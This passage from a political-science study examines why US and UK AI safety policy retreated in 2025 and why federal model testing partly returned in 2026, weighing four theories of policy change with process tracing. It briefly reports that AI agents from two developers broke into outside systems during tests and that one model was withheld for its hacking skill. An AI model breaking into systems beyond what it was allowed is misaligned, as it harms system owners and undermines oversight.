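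So by January 2025 nothing had discredited safety policy the way stagflation discredited Keynesian policy. Some of its advocates had lost credibility over one danger, and politicians such as Lieu had become harder to persuade. That helps explain why so few people defended the policy, but Trump's supporters had promised to repeal it for other reasons.

### Did the ideas matter, or were they cover for interests?

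Abiri believes the race argument survives because it serves powerful people. Companies prefer freedom from oversight, and politicians prefer a simple story. The companies' advice to the White House in March 2025 supports his view. OpenAI warned that China was determined to overtake America by 2030, and asked for relief from a patchwork of state rules. Google described a global competition and, in the same document, asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models.

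Other facts don't fit this explanation well. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, urged Congress in 2024 to keep the AI Safety Institute, so hostility to the institute did not come from its main industry partners. Companies with similar commercial interests also drew different conclusions from the idea of competition with China. Anthropic invoked that competition in its own advice, but asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models quickly.

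Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, explains why such disputes are hard to settle. Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, and beliefs tend to coincide with other possible causes. A minister who needs foreign investment will usually say that it is good for the country, whatever he believes. For the same reason, Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, considers it especially hard to identify the effect of ideas by comparing many cases, and recommends following individual decisions closely instead.

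To show that a change in ideas drove the retreat, an analyst has to establish three things. First, the decision-makers held the idea. This takes evidence beyond speeches, such as private notes or remarks that were awkward for the speaker to make. Second, the idea influenced the decision, meaning they would probably have chosen differently without it. Third, the idea came from somewhere other than the pressures of the moment, because otherwise those pressures are the real cause.

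Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary from July 2024, is a good test case. As Labour's spokesman in 2023 he answered the Bletchley Declaration by demanding binding rules for companies that develop powerful AI, and mocked Rishi Sunak as an "inaction man". Labour's election manifesto promised such rules. In office Kyle said ministers should show "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that spent more on innovation than the whole British state. He wanted to deal with them using the kind of statecraft Britain had previously reserved for other countries. The promised bill did not appear.

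The evidence that Kyle changed his beliefs is thin. He made both statements in public, the first as an opponent trying to embarrass a prime minister and the second as a minister trying to attract investors. He did not say that frontier models were safe, and his government still said it meant to legislate. The way he talked about companies certainly changed, and so did his view of how soon Britain should act.

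A new belief could have influenced the delay, since a minister who thinks of companies as something like foreign powers will negotiate before he legislates, but economic concerns explain it just as easily. Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7, had limited how much it could tax and borrow, and was counting on AI to improve public services cheaply. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers also feared losing American investment.

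The explanation fails on the third requirement. Kyle adopted his new view when he took his new job, and the reason he gave for it was the companies' spending. There is no sign that he got it from a book, an adviser or a school of thought. Matt Clifford, who wrote Labour's plan for using AI, had also prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, so even the adviser stayed the same. Kyle's new view seems mostly to describe the pressure he was under.

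Trump's advisers are better evidence that ideas drove the retreat, because several of them held their views before they had any power to act on them. Sacks and Andreessen, whose advice Trump's supporters in the technology industry took seriously, had long argued that regulation was a greater danger than AI. But both are also investors, so their long-held beliefs may also serve their business interests. Their record satisfies the first requirement and part of the third. It is unclear whether the president would have revoked the order without them, since he revoked dozens of others on the same day.

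### Was 2025 a third-order change?

In Hall's third-order change, policy goals change as a result of reflection on past experience. Trump changed the goals, but he revoked the old policy before his advisers had reviewed it.

The retreat also followed only part of the sequence in Hall's theory. Authority moved from specialists in the Commerce Department to the president's political advisers, and an election decided the matter, as in Britain in 1979. But there were no anomalies that the safety approach could not explain and no series of failed repairs. Hall, borrowing terms from the political scientist Hugh Heclo, thought that British politicians in the 1970s were both "puzzling", or working out what to do, and "powering", or winning the fight to do it. The change in January 2025 was mostly powering.

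A new paradigm lasts only if it changes how officials work. The firings at the AI Safety Institute and its new duty to oppose foreign regulation were steps in that direction. But in July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said NIST should go back to basics and develop standards and measurements for AI models. The institute had already been doing much of that work, so he objected more to how it was framed than to the work itself.

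Safety may never have become the ruling paradigm. Biden kept the older goal of economic and military competition and added safety as a second goal, which Trump removed. On Hall's scale, that removal was a third-order change in declared goals, but the safety goal had hardly begun to alter how the government worked.

### What could bring the old goal back

Governments can bring back policy tools without returning to the ideas that first justified them. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described this as very similar to the arrangements under Biden. According to Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, the White House was also considering requiring testing and approval before release. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said that models might have to be "proven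 safe, just like an FDA drug".

Officials who believe in the AI race can accept all of this. They can see a model that can break into networks as a weapon, and a country that wants to win will want to know what its weapons do and who else might get them. Hall would probably see the new tests as an adjustment within the existing framework. He might also compare these officials to Heath, who dropped his free-market promises under pressure because he had no developed theory to support them. The race metaphor gives officials similarly little help in refusing requests for tests.

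Restoring safety as a goal in its own right is harder. It would take a failure that people who believe in the race could not explain in terms of the race. They would see a Chinese cyberattack as a reason for America to move faster, and a theft of model weights as a reason for better security. Serious harm from an American model would be much harder to explain that way if its developer had released it early to stay ahead and no foreign power had tampered with it. Even then, they might first blame one careless company, stretching their ideas to fit the failure as British ministers did with pay limits.

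Carstensen's account of British policy after Thatcher suggests a slower route. Later governments kept her ideas but gradually changed their meaning. American officials could likewise come to define leadership in AI as having the most trustworthy models, and so build safety back into the goal without admitting that they had abandoned it. Either way, somebody would need to have a worked-out alternative ready. Baumgartner warns that leaders whose policy has plainly failed often stay in charge when nobody else is prepared to take over.

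## What evidence could tell the four explanations apart?

Each of the four theories gives a plausible explanation of January 2025. Politicians had come to see AI as a race, a rival coalition had won the White House, officials wanted data centres, and some of Trump's advisers had long thought regulation more dangerous than AI. All four statements could be true, so accepting one does not settle which mattered most. Telling the theories apart requires facts that would be likely if one were right and unlikely if another were.

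### One case, several stories

The theories also answer partly different questions. Punctuated equilibrium theory is about the size of policy changes, and Baumgartner says it aims to understand policy change in general, not to explain a single instance. The advocacy coalition framework is about whose beliefs a government adopts. Theories of structural power are about the limits on what governments dare to do, while accounts based on ideas are about the content of policy. Two of them could easily be right at once. Fear of losing investment might explain why Biden asked companies only for reports, and a contest between coalitions might explain why Trump stopped asking for them.

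Political scientists had similar trouble with an Australian mining tax. In 2010 Prime Minister Kevin Rudd proposed taxing the mining industry's "super profits". BHP, Rio Tinto and other companies fought the tax, and public support slumped after an aggressive advertising campaign. Rudd's own party replaced him with Julia Gillard, who watered the tax down. Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor argued in *The Structural Power of Business and the Power of Ideas* (2014) that the case showed that business power depends on how people perceive it.

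Marsh (2014), in *The Political Power of Big Business*, replied that Bell and Hindmoor had used only part of Lindblom's theory and so had explained only part of the case. But his reply relied largely on their account of events. Marsh and Chesters (2014), in *The Australian mining tax and the political power of business*, used the case to illustrate the power of big companies, especially through "investment strikes", though they thought mining companies were less free to use them. The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about the cause.

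### Hoops and smoking guns

Process tracing is a method for studying a single case. The researcher puts events in order and looks for evidence that bears on rival explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes the standard tests and illustrates them with a Sherlock Holmes story.

An explanation that fails a hoop test can be ruled out, but passing one doesn't prove an explanation true. The coalition account of the retreat holds that a rival coalition brought its beliefs with it into government. If so, its members must have wanted to end Biden's policy before they won. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal his AI order, so the account passes. But that promise also fits other explanations, such as a party pledging to repeal whatever its opponent had signed.

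Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, but failing one weakens it only slightly, since a guilty person may have thrown the gun away. Holmes finds an unusual surgical knife with the dead trainer and infers that he had planned to injure the horse. Collier points out that the clue's strength depends on how unusual the knife is. If many people carried such knives, the knife would be only a "straw in the wind", which makes an explanation more plausible without confirming it.

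Peter Kyle's remark about showing humility towards companies that spent more on innovation than the British state is a similar clue. It is a smoking gun for structural power in Britain if he was explaining why the promised AI bill was late, but only a straw in the wind if he was flattering investors while the bill waited for other reasons. A dated note from Kyle telling officials to hold the bill back because companies might invest elsewhere would remove most of the doubt.

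Several causes may have contributed to the retreat, so ruling out one explanation would not establish any of the others. Holmes can identify the horse as the culprit by eliminating the human suspects because the crime has only one culprit. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude each other.

Collier also describes a test that looks for side effects. Holmes notices some lame sheep and infers that the trainer had been practising on them. If fear of losing AI investment had driven the retreat, it should have had other effects too, such as making officials gentle with AI companies on other matters. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is some evidence against that explanation.

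### Putting numbers on a clue

Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman consider these named tests unnecessary, because evidence always supports an explanation by degrees. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. For two rival theories, A and B, it says:

odds on A after the evidence = odds on A before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

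This example compares structural power (A) with the coalition account (B) and assumes that one of them is the main explanation. The evidence is the Senate's July 2025 rejection of the proposed ban on state AI laws. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that structural power and the contest between coalitions are equally likely to have been the main force, at 50% each. If it was structural power, the Senate had a 0.2 chance of rejecting the ban, because many companies and investors wanted it. If it was the contest between coalitions, the chance was 0.5. The Senate's rejection then lowers the odds on structural power from even to 0.4 to 1 (0.2 ÷ 0.5), so its probability falls from 50% to about 29% (0.4 ÷ 1.4).

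But if senators did not think state laws threatened investment, the first probability might be 0.4. If the 99 votes came from several groups with different beliefs rather than one winning coalition, the second might be 0.3.

| Assumed chance of the vote under structural power | Assumed chance under the coalition account | Belief in structural power after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |
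| 0.4 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% |

The vote could therefore count heavily against structural power, slightly against it or slightly in its favour, depending on assumptions about which reasonable people disagree. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so although a result as lopsided as 99 to 1 was unlikely under either theory, chances of 0.02 and 0.05 would still give 29%.

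A second piece of evidence is that California, New York and Illinois later passed laws on frontier models, which also counts against structural power. Applying the same ratio of 0.4 would cut belief in the theory from 29% to 14%. But Fairfield and Charman insist on judging each piece of evidence in light of the earlier ones. If senators rejected the ban because they thought state laws harmless to investment, state legislators probably thought so too, which makes the new laws less surprising under the theory. With a ratio of 0.8 for this second piece of evidence, belief falls only to 24%.

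They also recommend comparing a theory with specific rivals rather than just with the claim that it is false. If the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene, the glove is weaker evidence against the suspect when the alternative culprit is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it than when it is a stranger. Where two causes may both have contributed, a researcher can treat different mixtures as separate hypotheses, from "almost entirely structural power" through "both equally" to "almost entirely coalitions". It is hard to define where one mixture ends and the next begins.

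Fairfield and Charman tried their method on a published study of Chile's 2005 tax reform, and they warn that the numbers in such work are partly arbitrary. They value the method mainly for showing where scholars disagree. In the Senate example, the disagreement is about whether senators thought the ban would affect investment, and a researcher could ask the senators about that.

### Merging theories, or making them compete

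*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Cairney, 2013) distinguishes three ways of using several theories. A researcher can merge them into one, use them side by side for different insights, or compare them and keep the best one.

Merging theories is risky because theorists may use the same words with different meanings. In a blog post about the article, Cairney imagines building a theory on the wisdom of five people, then putting them in a room and finding that they disagree about nearly everything. The advocacy coalition framework and structural power would be hard to merge, because the first starts from what people believe and the second from constraints that hold whatever they believe.

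Theories of policy change can sometimes be combined successfully. *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback* (Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt, 2019) combines the advocacy coalition framework with research on how policies create their own supporters and opponents, using German energy policy from 1983 to 2013 as its case. Government support made wind and solar power cheaper and more common, and the coalition for renewable energy grew larger and more varied, while those behind fossil fuels and nuclear power weakened.

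The merged theory could help explain why Biden's reporting duty ended while the testing institute survived, since only the institute had partners with a reason to defend it. But the theory is hard to test on AI safety policy, which has only about three years of evidence, compared with the thirty that Schmid and colleagues had.

Graham Allison made the side-by-side approach well known by giving three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis. According to Cairney, its weakness is that each theory has its own laborious methods, and few researchers have the resources to apply them all. They tend to take one case and work out how each theory would explain it, without applying its methods. Comparisons of theories using published accounts of 2025 have the same weakness. Nobody has yet combined a count of AI hearings, as Baumgartner and Jones would do, with a survey of the coalitions and interviews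 with investors.

A competition between theories needs rules, such as requiring clear concepts and claims that evidence could refute. Cairney agrees with these aims but doubts that any theory fully meets them. Researchers also tend to protect a theory's core claims while testing its minor ones. Cairney recommends that they check whether their evidence would also support a different, equally plausible explanation.

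### Business power through officials' beliefs

Combining the explanations based on business power and ideas could show why business power had more effect in 2025 than in 2023. Bell (2012), in *The Power of Ideas*, argues that structural power also depends on how government leaders perceive the threat from business, whereas most writers had asked how power shapes people's ideas.

*Business Politics is Usually About Attempts to Exert Influence Rather Than Power* (Bell and Hindmoor, 2024) describes what happens when a company says that a policy will force it to cut investment. Officials decide whether they believe the company, and whether lower investment would really cost jobs and growth. The same threat can therefore stop one government but not another. On this view, Biden's officials could impose a reporting duty because they did not expect it to drive investment away, whereas Trump's officials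 saw even light duties as a handicap.

The argument could also explain the Senate vote and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, if senators and defence officials doubted that anyone would stop building. But it could explain almost any outcome this way, because a researcher can always infer that officials believed the threat when companies win and doubted it when they lose. To avoid this, the researcher needs evidence of what officials believed other than the decision itself, which Jacobs also asks of explanations based on ideas.

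Even then, the belief has to be about investors. An official may oppose regulation because he thinks companies will leave or because he thinks government should keep out of business. The second belief fits the coalition account better. An official worried only about investment should relax when companies keep building under the new rules, but one who objects to government interference has no reason to. Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed California's SB 53, while AI companies were still investing heavily. This slightly favours the coalition account, though SB 53 had not yet taken effect and other companies were still complaining about state laws.

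Structuralists reply that Bell gives too much weight to what officials think. Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business*, object that Bell and Hindmoor treat economic structures as real and separate from people but deny them any causal power of their own. Circumstances can shape what officials do even if nobody recognises or mentions them. Marsh and colleagues suggest tracing over time how structures, people and ideas affect each other, but admit that it's hard to show the effect of something nobody can observe directly.

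In *Structural Power without the Structure*, Kalaitzake (2022) accepts that officials' ideas often matter, but argues that market pressure is sometimes so strong that those ideas make little difference. In his account, the older theory of Lindblom and Block is good at explaining the limits within which governments choose, and the newer work of Bell, Culpepper and others is good at explaining the choices. So the older theory should help explain what different governments have in common, and the newer work how they differ.

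Applied to AI, Kalaitzake's distinction would make the retreat a choice within limits. Structural power might explain why neither Biden nor Trump proposed to stop companies training frontier models. The difference between a reporting duty and none would then need another explanation, such as the contest between coalitions. This is a sensible way to combine the theories, but it uses structural power to explain what is hardest to test, because policies that governments never considered leave few records. Kalaitzake concedes that such limits are notoriously difficult to study.

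### What each theory would lead a researcher to expect

The table gives a reasonable set of predictions for each theory, though the theory's supporters might word some of them differently. Writing predictions down before looking at new evidence makes it harder to adjust a theory to fit the facts afterwards.

| Theory | Expected timing | Expected venue | Expected words | Expected trigger of reversal |
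|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuated equilibrium | A jump after a long calm, as attention rises | The issue leaves the specialists for the president, Congress, the courts or the states | A new image of AI spreads across institutions before or during the change | An alarming event that makes AI look dangerous again |
| Advocacy coalitions | Soon after an election or another shock gives one side authority | Wherever the winners hold authority; losers try elsewhere | Each side repeats its old arguments, but a different side now speaks for the government | A new shock, a change in who holds office, learning or a negotiated deal |
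| Structural power | When officials most fear losing investment | Places that companies can easily leave, and decisions the public ignores | Jobs, growth and competitiveness, from parties of left and right alike | Less need for the investment, weaker threats to leave or more public attention |
| Ideas | After failures that the old ideas cannot explain | Authority moves from established experts to advisers with a rival theory | A new definition of the problem, in private papers as well as speeches | Failures of the new ideas, with an alternative ready |

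Public statements are the weakest evidence in the table, because politicians can use whatever words they like. The timing is also less decisive than it looks. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a punctuation need not be a single event, and Baumgartner and Jones allow that one event can start a long "explosive process" that doesn't settle down for years. Supporters of their theory could therefore treat everything since 2023 as one unsettled period. That would fit the rapid swings in AI policy, but it would also make the theory harder to refute.

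### Records that would settle the most

The most valuable evidence would be papers from Trump's transition team between November 2024 and January 2025. They could show who put Biden's AI order on the list of 78 actions to revoke, and what reasons that person gave. If the papers included a prediction that companies would build abroad unless Trump revoked the order, that would be very strong evidence for structural power. A long argument about the dangers of regulation would support the coalition account or an account based on ideas. A bare list of Biden's orders would suggest that nobody had thought much about this one. Under American law, the public generally cannot request White House records until five years after a president leaves office, so leaks and memoirs will probably come first.

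Dated records of lobbying would help to distinguish persuasion from threats, and both from decisions that officials had already made. American lobbyists file quarterly reports naming the issues they worked on and the agencies they contacted, but not the day or content of each meeting. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. If Kyle began to talk differently about companies only after a series of meetings with them, lobbying would be a more likely cause than if the change came when he took office.

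What lobbyists say also matters. Bell and Hindmoor borrow a distinction from the political theorist Keith Dowding, in which a lobbyist who sincerely offers good reasons has influence and one who makes threats or conditional offers uses power. OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House about China's ambitions was an argument, so it is weak evidence of structural power unless someone also mentioned moving investment elsewhere.

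Congressional hearings offer better data than speeches because there are many of them, and researchers can code each one by date, committee and how witnesses described AI. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from 2023 through 2025 but took over the Senate only in January 2025. If House committees were already shifting their focus from AI's dangers to competition in 2024, the image of AI was changing before the election. If the shift happened mainly in the Senate, and only after the committee chairs changed, that would support the coalition account.

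Interviews could reveal beliefs that nobody wrote down. Bell and Hindmoor interviewed 25 people who handled government relations for some of Australia's largest companies. These lobbyists described nearly all their work as patient relationship-building and resisted the idea that they habitually used power. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to say this, and Bell and Hindmoor suspect that American lobbyists are more aggressive.

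Researchers studying the AI retreat would also need to interview officials, separately and about the same meetings. They should ask which options the officials rejected and why, and whether anyone expected the reporting duty to change where companies built. Officials who left in 2025 may talk more freely than those still in office, but their defeat may also bias their accounts. The interviews should start soon, before later events change what people remember.

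## Did federal testing of AI models return in 2026 in the way any theory expected?

In January 2025, Donald Trump ended the reporting requirement for the most capable AI models. In June 2026, he signed an order inviting companies to submit such models to the government for testing before release. A change of president cannot explain the second decision, so 2026 is a better test of the other theories than 2025.

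### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead it gave a select group of companies and agencies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials in Washington and led the White House to support some safety measures.

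The management of CAISI, the government's testing office, changed at about the same time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run it. In October, a senior Commerce official said the invitation had come six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That puts the invitation in or near April, though nobody has said publicly that Mythos was the reason for it.

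The White House also drafted an executive order, and an early outline asked companies for 90 days' access to new models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration abandoned that version in May, about two weeks before Trump signed the final order, after companies complained of overregulation. Technology executives and some of Trump's own advisers thought 90 days was too long, according to CIO Dive. Companies argued that the wait would slow their product releases (EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026)).

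On 2 June, Trump signed the shorter version as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to create secret tests of how well AI models can hack and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify.

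The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A company can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The company can work with officials to choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can protect important systems. The general public might wait longer than 30 days. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

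Much of the order is about defence against hackers. Agencies had to strengthen their own networks, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and the government could find and fix software flaws together. Commerce, which houses the testing office, only advised on the choice of tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it significant that Trump put an intelligence agency, instead of a civilian standards body, in charge of judging commercial products.

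### The export ban on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after inviting companies to cooperate, the administration barred everyone except US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban applied even to foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day, according to the Chatham House commentary *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

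On 26 June Anthropic said that the government had allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to selected large American companies and agencies. Lutnick lifted the ban on 30 June, and on 1 July Fable 5, which Anthropic considered better safeguarded than Mythos 5, became available to the public worldwide. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Officials approved the customers one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

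For eighteen days, Trump controlled two commercial models more tightly than Biden, whose order had given the government no power to take a model off the market, had ever tried to. But his officials improvised. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, obtained it in early June, and lost it within days. The episode may also have made the voluntary scheme less attractive, since companies that show the government a powerful model now have reason to fear a ban.

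### A testing framework that the public could not read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but would not describe the contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). On 4 August the White House presented it to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Gao reports that just before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

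Officials told the companies that, at least for now, the reviews would not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the next day. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued that open models increase competition and help defenders. But a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

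Early in September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the rules, while officials had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The White House had not released the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it apparently remained unpublished in early December. Outsiders therefore can't check how many models the government has tested, or what it does when a model performs badly.

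Some officials wanted to go further and circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, but it stalled in August (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

### The September accord and CAISSI

In mid-September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

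On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk, whose company xAI had become part of SpaceX. Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a board committee read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of turning the promises into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

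Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the 29 September meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both had signed Biden's pledges in 2023.

Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)), so CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

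The force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By the end of the year, each company is to hire its auditor and form an internal team to monitor safety. By the end of January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its controls and aim for a board committee to hold a first review. These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

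CAISI meanwhile lost independence. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials were paying more attention to testing, but less of the work was public.

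### How far was this a return?

The June order and Biden's Order 14110 both deal with models that could do serious damage, but they differ on almost every practical point.

| | Order 14110 (Biden, October 2023) | Order 14409 (Trump, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Developers had to report, under the Defense Production Act | Developers may take part or refuse |
| What developers provide | Information about training, security and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
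| Which models | Those above a published amount of computing power | Those above a secret level of hacking ability |
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of human control, with bias and privacy elsewhere in the order | Hacking |
| Who tests | Companies, using guidelines from NIST; the AI Safety Institute by agreement | Security agencies led by the NSA, in consultation with NIST |

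Trump's order is much weaker in law than Biden's, but the legal basis for Biden's reporting duty was disputed. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for shortages and production crises, and that Biden had no authority to use it to regulate AI. Trump revoked Biden's order before a court ruled on that argument.

Trump asked AI companies for more access to their models than Biden did. A company's report on its own tests can miss problems the company didn't look for, but an agency with access to the model can run its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute this kind of access to their major models before and after release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the June scheme as a continuation of the 2023 voluntary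 commitments with a new emphasis on security.

It is unclear how voluntary the scheme will be in practice. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, warn that firms that stay out may lose government contracts or the chance to become trusted partners. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies can't really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The June export ban supports her view. But this pressure depends on what officials notice and care about, and companies can't know in advance what officials will demand.

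The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other gaps. Developers could decline to take part, the secret threshold could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the June scheme, although CAISI's separate agreements with companies could still cover it.

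On Peter Hall's scale, the June order was a second-order change. Trump added new tools, such as the secret tests and the early-access scheme, but kept American dominance as the goal. He praised his removal of "bureaucratic constraints" in the order's opening paragraph. The Congressional Research Service treats innovation and security as two goals of the order, so one could argue that it was a third-order change. But when executives asked for a slowdown in September, Trump chose to continue the race, which suggests the ranking of goals had not changed.

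The return was therefore partial. The government became actively interested in testing again and had better access to models, but it did not restore a general legal duty on developers. The bias and privacy parts of the 2023 safety agenda did not return either.

### An alarming event, but no new image

The cause and speed of the return fit punctuated equilibrium theory. Mythos drew in officials who had paid little attention to AI testing, and Trump changed policy within two months. Decisions also moved to a new venue, from specialists at Commerce to the NSA in June and the director of national intelligence in October. But an executive order faces little institutional friction, so the speed is weak evidence for the theory.

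Mythos was also an unusual kind of alarming event. The nuclear accident and the financial scandals that scholars usually study had already happened when governments reacted. Mythos had not caused a disaster, and the public learned of the danger because its developer chose to announce it. Leicht had identified a problem with the case for safety rules, which was that it relied on harms nobody could yet see. Mythos helped with this problem because officials could check for themselves whether a model broke into a network.

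The theory was largely wrong about the policy image. On 29 September, Trump still described AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no second place, and promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. His officials had begun to treat some models as dangerous but still believed America had to build them first, and a model capable of hacking fits both views.

Policy also changed in modest steps in June, August, September, October and December, some of them after new alarms, such as the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed in the summer. This looks more like a series of small reactions than a single burst. Baumgartner and Jones would not be surprised that the testing office survived two changes of name, but they would probably expect renewed attention to strengthen it. Instead, it lost staff and independence in the autumn.

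### Which coalition used the shock?

Under the advocacy coalition framework, Mythos was an internal shock, which should have hurt the coalition in charge. Instead, that coalition took advantage of it. National-security officials gained authority, while the safety advocates who had predicted that models would become dangerous hackers got some of the tests they wanted but no government posts.

Trump kept his core commitments to American dominance and to avoiding compulsory licences, but changed secondary matters such as who tests a model and when. The framework predicts this pattern for a policy whose founders are still in power. Officials also seem to have learned, since in 2025 they treated concern about dangerous models as an excuse for regulation, and a year later they were writing secret tests for such models.

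It is harder to say who belonged to which coalition, because both the 90-day draft and some of the objections to it came from inside the administration. A view of how dangerous the models are is a policy core belief, so people who disagree about it may not belong to the same coalition. Cairncross and the NSA might form a separate security coalition, but there is too little public evidence to show that they coordinated.

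The September letter signed by both left and right is better evidence that new alliances were forming, because its signatories agreed and also acted together. But they had no legal authority, and the White House did not publish the document they asked for. The conservative groups that had begun campaigning for tougher rules in the spring may give such alliances more influence with Republicans.

### What industry changed, and what it could not stop

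The clearest sign of business power in the episode is that companies got the 90-day period cut to 30 days. But they did so by complaining, which is instrumental power. If officials had feared losing investment as much as theories of structural power suggest, they might never have drafted a 90-day period. Zuckerberg's reported authorship of the accord is also instrumental power, and unusually direct, since it would mean that the head of a company wrote the terms the government would ask his company to follow.

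Trump did speak about investment in the way the structural theory expects. At the press conference on the accord, he said that AI would produce "unbelievable growth" and suggested that companies would be "forced to go overseas" if local opposition to data centres continued. This is good evidence that he believed companies might leave. However, he was talking about where they could build, and no company is known to have threatened to leave over 30 days of testing.

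The export ban counts against the theory. It took two of a leading developer's newest products off the market when, according to Chatham House, two of the country's most powerful technology companies were close to going public. Chatham House thought such unpredictability was bad for investors. Supporters of the theory could explain the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic by arguing that a government can punish one company while its rivals keep building. That argument is weaker for June 2026, when officials also restricted OpenAI's models. Supporters can still point out that the government lifted the ban within three weeks.

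Companies also disagreed about what they wanted. As Gao describes their positions in August, OpenAI wanted one federal standard to replace state laws. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, and it opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. Google proposed an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary audits. The White House gave the makers of open models their exemption but adopted none of the compulsory rules Anthropic wanted.

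Three of the most powerful people in the industry called for a slowdown, and Trump refused. That is hard to explain if companies simply get what they ask for. Structural power explains this better than lobbying does, because a slowdown might have reduced the investment he was counting on, whoever proposed it. But his belief in a race with China explains the refusal equally well.

### Old functions in the language of security

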